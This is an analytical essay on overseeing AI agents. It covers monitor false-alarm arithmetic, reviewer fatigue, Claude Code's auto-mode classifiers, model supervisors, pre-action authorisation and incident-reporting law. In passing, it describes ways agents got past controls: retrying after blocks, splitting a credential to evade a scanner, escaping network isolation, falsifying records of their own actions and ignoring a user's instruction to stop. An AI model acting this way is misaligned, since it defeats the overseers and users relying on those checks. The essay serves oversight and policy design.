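A larger company might run a million agent sessions a day, of which 100 go wrong. Its monitor catches 90% of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the good ones. This sounds accurate, but the company has so many good sessions that the monitor raises about 5,000 false alerts a day and only 90 real ones. The chance that an alert is real is

$$\frac{0.9\times0.0001}{0.9\times0.0001+0.005\times0.9999}\approx1.8\%.$$

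At five minutes each, 5,090 alerts take 424 hours to review, a full day's work for 53 people. Even if the monitor caught all 100 bad sessions, fewer than 2% of its alerts would be real. To reduce the workload, the company has to reduce false alarms, usually by adding a second filter that rechecks whatever the first one flags.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports results for such a pair. In auto mode, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, replaces most of its requests for human approval with checks by a model. The first check gives a yes or no without reasoning and leans towards blocking. The second reasons about the actions the first one flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls, the first check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together wrongly blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, adding the second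 check raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two together could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

The second check therefore removed about 95% of the false alarms and 11% of the correct ones. If a second filter did the same for the company with a million sessions, its day would change as follows:

| | One filter | Two filters |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts | 90 | 80 |
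| False alerts | 5,000 | 235 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 1.8% | 25% |
| Reviewers needed | 53 | 3 or 4 |
| Bad sessions missed | 10 | 20 |

The company might not do as well, because its first filter already raises far fewer false alarms than Anthropic's. Anthropic also measured false alarms per action rather than per session. At a rate of 0.4% per action, 55% of harmless sessions with 200 actions would have at least one false alarm.

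In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model detected that an action was dangerous but wrongly classed it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A hurried human reviewer could easily make the same mistake.

Auto mode also keeps most blocked actions from reaching a person, alerting one only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. After each refusal, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. This avoids a long queue of alerts but gives a persistent agent several attempts. If each dangerous attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one of the first three would get through 43% of the time.

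### What people do with a real alert

The arithmetic so far assumes that a reviewer who opens a real alert recognises it as real. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of this with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding tasks in a test environment and approved or refused each of the agent's requests. They knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the requests. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

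Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. Asking a person about every action as well as using auto mode would have raised the share of commands stopped by about half a percentage point, to 89.6% (943 commands). Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

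Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a likely reason. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 requests may have clicked through them faster from the start. The testers also had none of their own data at risk, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in letting its agent run without interruptions. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

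People did much better in a preregistered experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven.

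One reason for the gap between 13.6% and 59.6% may be that more than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment were overreach, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones. Yan also described the actions in plain language, and the session was short. Fewer than 2% of alerts in real use are genuine, so the people who review them are in a position closer to that of Anthropic's testers.

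In another of Yan's groups, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participant. It referred all seven overreach actions, so detection was perfect, but participants approved 46% of them. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of consequence. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, and then approved 67% of the overreach actions they were asked about. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action. (Yan recruited some of its members later, without random assignment.)

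Better displays may not solve the problem either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In one case the agent logged that it had added three items to a shopping basket, and the participant believed the log although the basket in the browser contained two. The researchers then designed an interface that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With 12 participants, a small gain in accuracy could have gone unnoticed.

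Experienced users rely less on approvals. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes this as a sign that oversight changes form with experience instead of disappearing.

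That may be right, but these numbers are not evidence that people interrupt in time to prevent harm. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to notice a mistake and stop it.

These problems are familiar to researchers who study automation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews decades of work on how people accept a machine's suggestions too readily and pay less attention when it rarely needs them. The paper also applies to agents an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when they have to intervene. Security teams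 already have this difficulty. Srikumar and Nguyen describe analysts who face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and cite a burnout rate of 71%.

### When extra review makes things worse

If reviewers tire, sending them more alerts can reduce the number of dangerous actions they stop. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who catches everything until she has handled $C$ cases and then gets steadily worse. After $\ell$ cases, her chance of catching a dangerous action is

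$$r(\ell)=\max\bigl(0.2,\;1-0.02\max(0,\ell-C)\bigr).$$

Turan simulated this reviewer on 125 actions by a coding agent, most of them hard to judge. When her capacity was 25, sending her every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best setting sent her 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. The result follows from the assumed formula, which Turan did not fit to real people.

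The formula nevertheless shows how a second filter could help the company with a million sessions stop more bad ones, even though fewer would reach its reviewers. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each alert sees 96 a day. If her capacity is 25 alerts a day, she would catch about 57% of the real ones. With one filter, the 53 reviewers would therefore stop about 51 of the 100 bad sessions, although the monitor had flagged 90. With two filters, 13 reviewers could take about 24 alerts each and, without tiring, stop all 80 bad sessions that reached them.

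Real reviewers would catch fewer in both cases, since even the freshest of Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands. An operator can test its own reviewers by mixing known bad cases into the queue, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends. It also suggests leaving some decisions entirely to people, so that they keep the skills they need for reviewing.

An attacker can exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when a guard sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the malicious action got through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. With a guard that sent only 26%, the reviewer caught it every time until there were about 100 harmless actions.

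### A model as the reviewer

A model does not get tired, so the company could have one review the alerts. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested five models as live supervisors of agents doing office work for an invented online shop. Before every irreversible action, such as a refund, the supervisor saw the run so far and could either allow the action or replace it with another. It could intervene only once per run. After an intervention, the study ran the agent five times from the replacement action and five times from the original action, then compared the results.

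The supervisors intervened in at least 59 of the 62 runs that were going to fail, but this often did not fix the problem. The interventions raised the success rate by only 31 to 46 percentage points.

GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, had the largest gap between explaining failures and preventing them. Its corrections raised success by 45 points when it reviewed the whole run afterwards, knowing the run had failed, and by 31 points when it supervised live. As a live supervisor, it tended to step in early and make the agent read another document, after which the agent could still make its original mistake. An operator choosing a live supervisor should therefore test it on live decisions rather than on its explanations of past incidents.

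The supervisors wrongly intervened in one to eight of 25 good runs. These interventions did no measurable damage, because the agent usually finished its task anyway. But 71% of the test runs were heading for failure. Even the lowest rate, one in 25, would mean 40,000 needless interventions a day at the company with a million sessions.

### Deciding before the action or after it

These delays matter because the agent keeps working while people decide. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, argues that monitoring cannot solve this because it records effects only after they occur, so a control must authorise each action before it happens. Faramesh converts a proposed action to a standard form, checks it against a policy and the current state of the system, and then permits it, denies it or defers it to a person. The tool runs the action only if it receives a signed permit for that exact action. If the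 check fails or times out, Faramesh denies or defers the action.

In Fatmi's tests on a single developer's computer, the median decision took 2.24 milliseconds, and 95% took less than 9.61 milliseconds. All attempts to call the tools directly failed. An action ran without a valid permit in 0.07% of attempts, which Fatmi attributes to faults and malformed requests introduced by the test program.

Deciding before the agent acts changes the effect of a delay. If Faramesh defers a suspicious letter at 10:00 and the bank takes 48 minutes to deal with it, the letter goes out late or not at all, but it discloses nobody's income in the meantime.

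The main objection is that a rule can stop only what somebody thought to forbid. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that constraints on agents rely on operators being able to predict failures, and that monitoring exists for the failures they cannot predict. Permitted steps can also add up to a harmful result, as when OpenAI's long-running model got a credential past a scanner by splitting it in two and rejoining the pieces at runtime. Faramesh could miss such a sequence because Fatmi deliberately leaves the agent's intentions out of scope.

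Enforcing a rule also depends on recognising what an action does. Yan built a prototype that uses a model to sort tools by their descriptions into categories such as spending or deleting. In a simulation of a rule forbidding a whole category, the prototype failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to it and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Referring uncertain cases to a person cut the misses to 11% but raised the needless interruptions to 7%.

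Fatmi is right that recording an action, such as sending a letter, doesn't undo it. But as the critics point out, permitting one action doesn't establish whether the next five are acceptable. An operator can check each action before it happens and also monitor the sequence, pausing the session if necessary. The operator then has to choose a response for each kind of action.

| Response | Delay | Main cost | Reversibility |
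|---|---|---|---|
| Block automatically | Milliseconds for a rule, longer for a model | Good work lost to false alarms | The action never happens, unless the check misses it |
| Pause for review | As long as the queue and the review take | Reviewers' time and idle agents | The action has not happened yet, but a tired reviewer may approve it |
| Alert while the agent continues | None for the agent | Reviewers' time | The operator has to undo whatever happened before the stop |

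Alerts after the fact are therefore best for actions that the operator can easily undo. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes letting automated rules handle those and keeping human review for irreversible, unusual or high-impact actions. Human review could still be a lot of work. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its programming interface appear irreversible. For the bank's agent, which takes 500,000 steps a day, the same share would mean 4,000 pauses for review each day. At five minutes each, they would occupy about 42 reviewers working eight-hour days.

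### What a stop leaves behind

Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but the agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. A typed instruction is only more input to the model, which may not follow it. A dependable stop has to work from outside the model, by ending the agent's program or cancelling its credentials.

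Even then, some of the agent's work may continue. When the bank stops its loan agent at 10:48, the mail server may still have 40 letters waiting to print, and a sub-agent may still be working with its own credentials. A stop can also leave a job half done, such as when the agent has marked a loan as refused but has not yet written to the applicant. Staff therefore need both a switch to stop the agent and a list of everything it started.

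Undoing the finished work is harder. The bank can restore a loan record from a backup, but it cannot take back one customer's income data after another customer has seen it. Other people may also have acted on the result, as they did when OpenAI's model published its work on GitHub and later entries built on it.

Canale and Soulis could undo every action because their simulated online shop stores its entire state. They restored each of the 62 failed runs to the moment before a chosen step and made one correction there. With corrections from the best of 13 models, the agent then succeeded 56% of the time, but five of the runs failed whichever model made the correction. When the agent retried from its first irreversible action without a correction, it succeeded 3.5% of the time, although Canale and Soulis had deliberately selected failures that tend to recur. An operator that rolls back an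 agent and restarts it should therefore expect many of the same mistakes.

Delaying an effect is often easier than reversing it. If the bank held every letter for an hour before printing, the letters written between 10:00 and 10:48 would still be unprinted when the agent stopped. Staff would have to cancel the queued letters as well as stop the agent. An hour's delay matters little for post, but it would not suit an agent that answers customers in a live chat.

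### What real-time monitors cost to run

Older estimates of how much compute real-time monitoring needs can be too high or too low. Screening what a model writes now takes little compute, with the overhead of Anthropic's classifiers falling from 23% to about 1%. But following what an agent does over a long session can take much more, and OpenAI's newer monitoring adds roughly 20%.

Auto mode's cost is probably nearer the low end. Anthropic says only that it uses "a small number of extra tokens per tool call", and has stopped charging most Claude Code users for them. The saving comes from checking in two stages. The first check produces a single token, and the second can reuse most of the computation used to read the session. If the bank's agent took 500,000 steps a day and the first check flagged 8.5% of them, only 42,500 would need reasoning. At an assumed 1,000 tokens each, that is about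 43 million tokens a day, compared with 500 million if the model reasoned about every step.

Careful supervision uses far more tokens. The five supervisors that Canale and Soulis tested produced between 1,008 and 8,660 tokens at each check, and the two with the best results wrote the most. A run had 17 checks on average, so supervising a run with no interventions would take between 17,000 and 147,000 tokens, plus those needed to reread the session at each check. Five models are too few to establish that longer reasoning caused the better results.

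Whether an expensive monitor is worth it depends largely on how much human review it saves. Suppose each of the company's million daily sessions costs 10 cents in computing. A monitor that adds 20% would cost $20,000 a day, and one that adds 1% would cost $1,000. The 53 reviewers, at $40 an hour, would cost about $17,000 a day, which brings the total for the cheap monitor to about $18,000. If the expensive monitor raised so few false alarms that four reviewers were enough, its total would be slightly higher, at about $21,000. If it raised as many false alarms as the cheap one, its total would be about $37,000.

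## What regulators, auditors and other outsiders can see

The bank's alerts and test results go to its own staff. The banking supervisor, the outside auditor and the applicants see them only if the bank shares them. Most of the disclosures the law requires from operators are reports of harm.

An engineer disconnected the letter filter on Monday, and a compliance officer discovered this on Wednesday, before any improper letter went out. In the European Union, the loan agent would probably count as high-risk under the AI Act, since the National Law Review lists credit assessment among the high-risk uses. The European Commission's official text of *Article 73* (2026) requires reports of "serious incidents", which the Act defines by their results, such as a death or a breach of someone's fundamental rights. The filter was disconnected for 50 hours without any such result, so nobody would have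 had to report it. If a letter revealing an applicant's income had gone out on Tuesday, the disclosure might well have qualified, and the authority would have learned about the filter only as the cause of an incident.

### Who has to report, and how soon

The American state laws would not apply to the bank. They cover companies that train "frontier models", which the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) describes as general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. A bank that builds its agent on another company's model is not a developer under these laws. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

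The table compares the main reporting duties. New York's come from the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), and Illinois's come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| Instrument | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days after awareness, 10 for a death, 2 for a widespread infringement or disrupted critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | No fixed list in the article; a complete report may follow an incomplete one |
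| EU code of practice for general-purpose models (voluntary) | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office | Dates, harm, chain of events, root cause |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California |
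| Illinois, SB 315 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description |
| White House accord (September 2026) | No legal trigger | No legal deadline | Nobody with a legal right to a report | Voluntary |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must inform a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

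The AI Act also requires logging, human oversight and monitoring after a system goes on the market. These requirements create records that an authority can request, but they do not alert the authority when a control stops working. Srikumar and Nguyen doubt that most companies could meet the Act's requirement for effective oversight of agents, because regulators assume companies have monitoring tools that those in banking and healthcare do not yet have.

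Several of these duties have not started. The EU's Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems such as the bank's from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026), which the site checked on 10 November 2026.

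The governor of Illinois signed the state's frontier AI safety law on 6 July 2026, as WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reported. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and undergo an audit begin a year later. The incident-reporting section sets no later date, so it should apply from 2027.

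### Failures that no law makes reportable

New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in nearly the same words. Three of the four kinds require harm: access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that causes death or injury. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.

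The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". It applies even if the deception causes no harm. It does not cover a control that an engineer disconnects by accident or one that an agent gets past openly.

OpenAI's agents reached the internet without authorisation on 26 May 2026. This was plainly a control failure, but it injured nobody, and the agents did not need to deceive OpenAI to do it. The July break-in at Hugging Face comes closer to requiring a report, because some agents falsified records of their own actions. But METR found only small and obvious falsifications, and the developer would have to decide whether they showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It could reasonably decide that they did not, and the state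 would then receive no report of the largest known incident of this kind.

New York's legislature first passed a broader definition of a reportable incident. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it included "the critical failure of any technical or administrative controls" if the failure gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Such a failure would have been reportable before anyone was hurt. The 2026 amendment, published by the New York State Senate, repealed the article and replaced it with one that lacks this trigger.

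The change seems to have been part of a wider effort to match California. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the amendment brought the law closer to California's and aligned some key definitions. Companies benefit from following one definition, but the same failures now go unreported in all three states. If the laws work as a national standard, as Davis Wright Tremaine expects, this reporting gap extends to the whole country.

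A good argument against reporting every control failure is that it would produce too many trivial reports. Suppose a developer has 50 controls and each fails once in 90 days on average. It would file about 200 reports a year, and ten such developers would file about 2,000, or eight every working day. Most would describe a script that crashed and restarted. The word "critical" in the first New York version would have excluded many of these, but each company would have defined it differently.

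A quarterly list would be easier to manage. New York and Illinois already require large developers to send a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A developer could attach a table showing each control that failed that quarter, how long it was down and who noticed. Regulators would learn of these failures too late to intervene, but they could see whether the same control kept failing.

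### The clock starts when the operator knows

A reporting deadline limits only the delay after detection. If the operator detects the failure at $t_D$ and has $L$ days to report it, the regulator's delay can be as long as

$$(t_D-t_F)+L.$$

The Hugging Face break-in shows how the two parts compare. It began on 11 July, and OpenAI recognised the agents as its own nine days later, on 20 July. If the break-in had been reportable, a 72-hour deadline counted from 20 July would have fallen on 23 July, 12 days after the break-in began. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August, 24 days after it began. OpenAI went public on 21 July, before either date.

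When a reporting deadline starts running can matter more than how long it is. New York's 72 hours can begin when a developer learns facts that support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. OpenAI's on-call responders knew on 27 June that agents were using the package server to reach other parts of the network. If that knowledge had started the 72 hours for a control-failure report, it would have been due on 30 June, 11 days before the break-in. But the responders did not think the behaviour was serious enough to stop the run, so they would probably not have thought it serious enough to report to a state.

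In the EU, the market surveillance authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. Together with the 15 days for reporting an ordinary serious incident, this allows 22 days from awareness to official action. These deadlines suit deciding whether a product should stay on the market, but they are too long for stopping an agent that could do harm within hours.

The contents of a report also limit what its recipient can learn. New York's form and the report that Illinois requires each include only one date, the date of the incident. A regulator therefore cannot work out how long the control had not been working or how long the operator took to notice. Four dates would be enough: when the control failed, when someone noticed, when someone intervened and when harm occurred. An operator that did not know when the control failed could say so, which would be useful information about its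 monitoring.

Article 73 includes a rule about evidence that American lawmakers could adopt. Until it has informed the authorities, a provider may not investigate in a way that alters the system and might affect a later study of the causes. OpenAI wiped the agents' message board as a side effect of rebuilding its package server in early July, though the rule might not have covered that server. An operator under attack cannot leave a compromised machine running while it writes to a regulator, but it can usually take a copy first.

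The public sees much less than the regulator. New York and Illinois exempt incident reports from their freedom-of-information laws, and each will instead publish a yearly report with anonymous, combined information. New York's first is due from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. People in Illinois might therefore wait almost two years to learn of an incident that happened in January 2027.

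### What a yearly audit would add

Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring outside audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from relying on documents that developers write about themselves to "independent verification". From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result.

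The auditor checks whether the company follows its own published safety framework and the rest of this section of the law. The auditor's report must describe material deviations, assess the company's internal controls in detail and list the information the auditor reviewed. The framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. This gives the auditor good grounds to ask whether monitoring works, although the law does not require the auditor to disable a control and check whether anyone notices. A company could follow its framework fully and still have a monitor that doesn't work if the framework never required anyone to test the monitor.

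A yearly visit is also a poor way to catch a control while it is down. If the auditor inspected the controls on one random day a year, the visit would have a 15% chance of coinciding with a 54-day failure, which is how long OpenAI's first loss of network isolation lasted by the longest measure. For a failure lasting eleven and a half days, the chance would be 3%. The auditor has to find failures that the visit misses in the records, which may be incomplete, or in test results from the rest of the year.

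The usual objection to giving outsiders this much access is that it could expose trade secrets. The Illinois General Assembly addressed this by letting the auditor see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. It also allowed the company to restrict copying and note-taking or to require the auditor to read everything on its premises. These restrictions protect secrets well, but they could make a large investigation impractical. METR's team needed AI agents to get through some 1,300 transcripts. An auditor who could not take copies away would need similar tools inside the company, and might have to use the company's own model to check its records.

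Outsiders may not see all of the auditor's findings. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. Both can request access, but the law still allows redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. New York allows redactions on the same grounds in documents that developers publish, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026). In both states, the developer must explain the redactions as far as those concerns permit and keep the full text for five years.

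Those are reasonable grounds for withholding a description of how a filter detects an attack, but weak grounds for withholding the fact that a filter was down for 11 days in March. A competitor can't learn how to build a filter from the length of a past failure, and an attacker can learn very little from it once the filter is repaired.

An auditor could also settle questions that outsiders cannot. Carlucci and colleagues used published safety frameworks, laws and similar documents to describe a typical AI developer, and looked for the person or team responsible for each safety task. These documents were fairly detailed on access controls, sandboxes and monitoring, but they named nobody responsible for reporting incidents, writing the quarterly risk summaries, maintaining access policy, or pausing and restricting an agent. They named someone who could expand a model's deployment before an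 audit, but nobody who could reduce it.

Companies may well have such people and not mention them. Carlucci and colleagues make that point, and they studied a composite developer instead of a real one. Still, an outsider who reads that a company "can pause" its agents learns little without knowing who makes the decision. Waiting for a manager took 15 of the 48 minutes in the earlier example of the bank's response. Illinois requires the auditor to examine which senior staff are responsible and whether they have enough authority, which should partly answer the question of who decides.

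### Proposals for a closer view

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) examines three ways of giving outsiders more information: agent identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring. An identifier shows people and systems that they are dealing with an agent, and which one. If the traffic that reached Hugging Face had carried an identifier, the company could have contacted OpenAI as soon as it noticed the attack, instead of announcing a break-in by an unknown party.

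An agent that has escaped its controls may not carry an identifier, though. A gateway can add one only to traffic that passes through it, and OpenAI's agents had found a way out that the company did not know about. Identifiers are therefore more useful when an agent misbehaves on its normal route, such as when a loan agent sends a credit bureau the wrong customer's details. A missing identifier could become a warning sign, but only once nearly all legitimate agents carry one.

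Sharing full activity logs would give outsiders the most information but also raise the strongest privacy objection. A supervisor that collected every bank's logs, including the pay slips and tax returns in them, would be an attractive target for thieves. Srikumar and Nguyen want any shared format to specify from the start what goes into the log, who can read it and how long it is kept. A simpler protection is to leave the logs with the bank and give outsiders only what they need to check the controls.

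For the letter filter, the bank could report four numbers an hour: letters posted, letters checked, test letters sent and test letters refused. The bank's auditor would have seen at 10:00 on Monday that the filter had checked no letters and refused no test letters. The numbers contain no customer data or details of how the filter works. But an attacker could use them to tell when the filter was down, so the bank should send them to one recipient over a secure connection and publish totals only after repairs.

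The bank would still be producing those numbers itself. To check them, the auditor could submit some test cases of her own. With the bank's prior consent, but without telling the staff who run the filter, she could apply for a loan under an invented name. If her letter went through in a week when the bank reported that its filter had refused every test letter, she would know something was wrong with either the filter or the report.

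#### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories. Unlike a yearly auditor, such an evaluator could be there when an alert arrives. On 27 June, an evaluator with access to OpenAI's alert queue could have asked why a run should continue after its agents had begun using a package server as a message board. That question could have made someone reconsider, even if the evaluator had no power to stop the run.

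How much evaluators see depends on the terms of their access. METR's six days at OpenAI did not cover the effectiveness of the safeguards or the events of May. An evaluator working there all year under the same restrictions would still be unable to examine either. To find out whether staff notice failures, the evaluator would need live access to alerts, permission to arrange unannounced exercises, and the right to publish the results without the company's approval.

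Long access can make evaluators less independent. An evaluator who works beside the same engineers for a year may come to share their view of what is normal, and she depends on the company for access. Rotating evaluators would reduce the first problem but would also remove people just as they had learned how the systems work. If a common fund paid the evaluators, they would still need the company's permission.

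#### Safety cases and published measures

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's controls hold. Engineers have used safety cases for hazardous equipment for decades, and OpenAI discussed them for AI in September 2026. For the bank's letters, a short one might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would make the evidence out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Every letter passes through the filter | Filter log matched against the operating system's record | An update to the harness or the mail tool |
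| The filter blocks improper letters | Sample of letters with independent verdicts | A new loan product or a new model |
| Staff notice within a day if it stops | Unannounced exercises | New staff or changed alert settings |
| Staff can cancel letters before they leave | Timed drills | A faster way of sending letters |

This format helps outsiders see where the argument is weakest. All four claims must be true, so a reviewer who is 90% sure of each, and whose doubts are unrelated, can be only about 66% sure of the whole case. The third column matters most for seeing failures as they happen, because it lists when the bank should stop relying on the case. Without that column, a safety case describes the controls only as they were when it was signed.

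If a laboratory had argued in a safety case in May that its agents could not reach the internet, that claim would have been false from 26 May. Some of OpenAI's staff saw the evidence at about that time. The safety case would have helped only if those staff had known about the claim and had a duty to report that it was false.

Some proposals aim for regular measurements instead of an argument. In *AGL-1*, Sure (2026) describes a governance layer for companies that use AI. Company leaders should see figures for "control effectiveness", policy violations, incident trends and how complete the company's list of AI systems is. For a regulator or an investigation, the company would assemble an "audit bundle" of the relevant policies, logs, approvals and repairs, so that an auditor would not have to reconstruct events from partial logs and screenshots. But Sure gives no formula for control effectiveness,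 and describes AGL-1 as a reference model, not an empirical benchmark.

The choice of formula matters because an operator that misses many of its control failures can look safer when judged by the number of incidents it reports. Suppose one company reports 2 control failures in a year and another reports 12. In unannounced exercises, the first notices 20% of planted failures and the second notices 90%. The best estimates of the true numbers of failures are then 10 and about 13. If the second company runs three times as many agents, its controls fail less often per agent, yet it would look six times worse based on reported failures alone. Companies should therefore publish the share of planted failures they noticed alongside the number of real ones they found.

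### When no one holds the whole record

These proposals all assume that somebody has the relevant records. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, warns of failures that arise between agents and "that no single organisation's controls can reach". It divides deployments into three tiers by how much governance the agents share.

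Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent and can stop any of them, as with the bank's 20 copies of its loan agent. Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, as the bank and a credit bureau might, and none can act on the whole system alone. In open environments, agents interact with unknown parties through public infrastructure that no central authority runs. The operator's own controls cover less of the risk in each of these settings than in the one before.

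The bank's agent might misread an applicant's income and send the figure to the bureau's agent, which stores it. A week later, the bank's agent asks the bureau's agent to confirm the income and gets the same wrong figure back. The bank's log shows a matching answer from an outside source, and the bureau's log shows a correct reply based on a stored record. Both sets of controls could be working as intended, even though the bank has only checked its figure against a copy of that figure.

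Only someone who could combine the two logs would notice that the figure had come back to where it started. The bank and the bureau could agree to keep each figure's origin attached to it and to exchange the matching traces after an error. Separate agreements soon become unmanageable, since 20 organisations would need 190 to cover every pair. Common rules for all 20 are more practical, and could name an investigator with the right to collect the traces from everyone involved.

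In the Hugging Face case, too, the victim had evidence of the break-in and OpenAI had the agents' transcripts. Nobody connected the two until 20 July, four days after the public notice. New York and Illinois will accept incident reports from the public, so a victim could report what had happened to a state office, which could then ask developers to search their records. This would work best if the office acted quickly, but the law lets it choose whether to review reports from the public, while requiring it to review those from developers.

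In an open environment, there may be nobody to ask. The Australian framework identifies who can act on each risk and describes the gap where no existing actor can, but it does not recommend policy. The bank's one remaining control in that situation is to keep its agent from dealing with strangers whose records it could never obtain.

### Reading what arrives

Nearly all these arrangements still rely on self-reporting. The Illinois law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though it exempts those made reasonably and in good faith. That deters lying, but an operator isn't lying if it sincerely believes that its failed monitor is working. Whistleblowers can help when they know more than the operator has reported, and auditors can help when the records exist. An outsider can discover a failure that nobody inside has noticed only by running a test or hearing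 from a victim.

Regulators also have to understand what they receive. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governing agents takes technical expertise and costly institutions that governments currently struggle to provide. They add that dividing the work between national authorities and the EU's AI Office could delay action. The Digital Omnibus gives the AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This may reduce confusion, but it adds to the office's work.

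The EU's guidance on reporting serious AI incidents is an early sign of the strain. Article 73 required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September, eight weeks after the final version was due, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*.

How much a regulator can oversee depends heavily on what it asks for. If ten developers each sent a 30-page summary every quarter, one analyst reading 20 pages an hour could finish a year's worth in 60 hours. No state office could examine every developer all year as closely as METR's team examined the Hugging Face episode. But an office could read a page of failure dates and test results from each developer, choose the two or three developers whose pages looked wrong, and send someone to disable a control there and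 time how long the staff took to notice.
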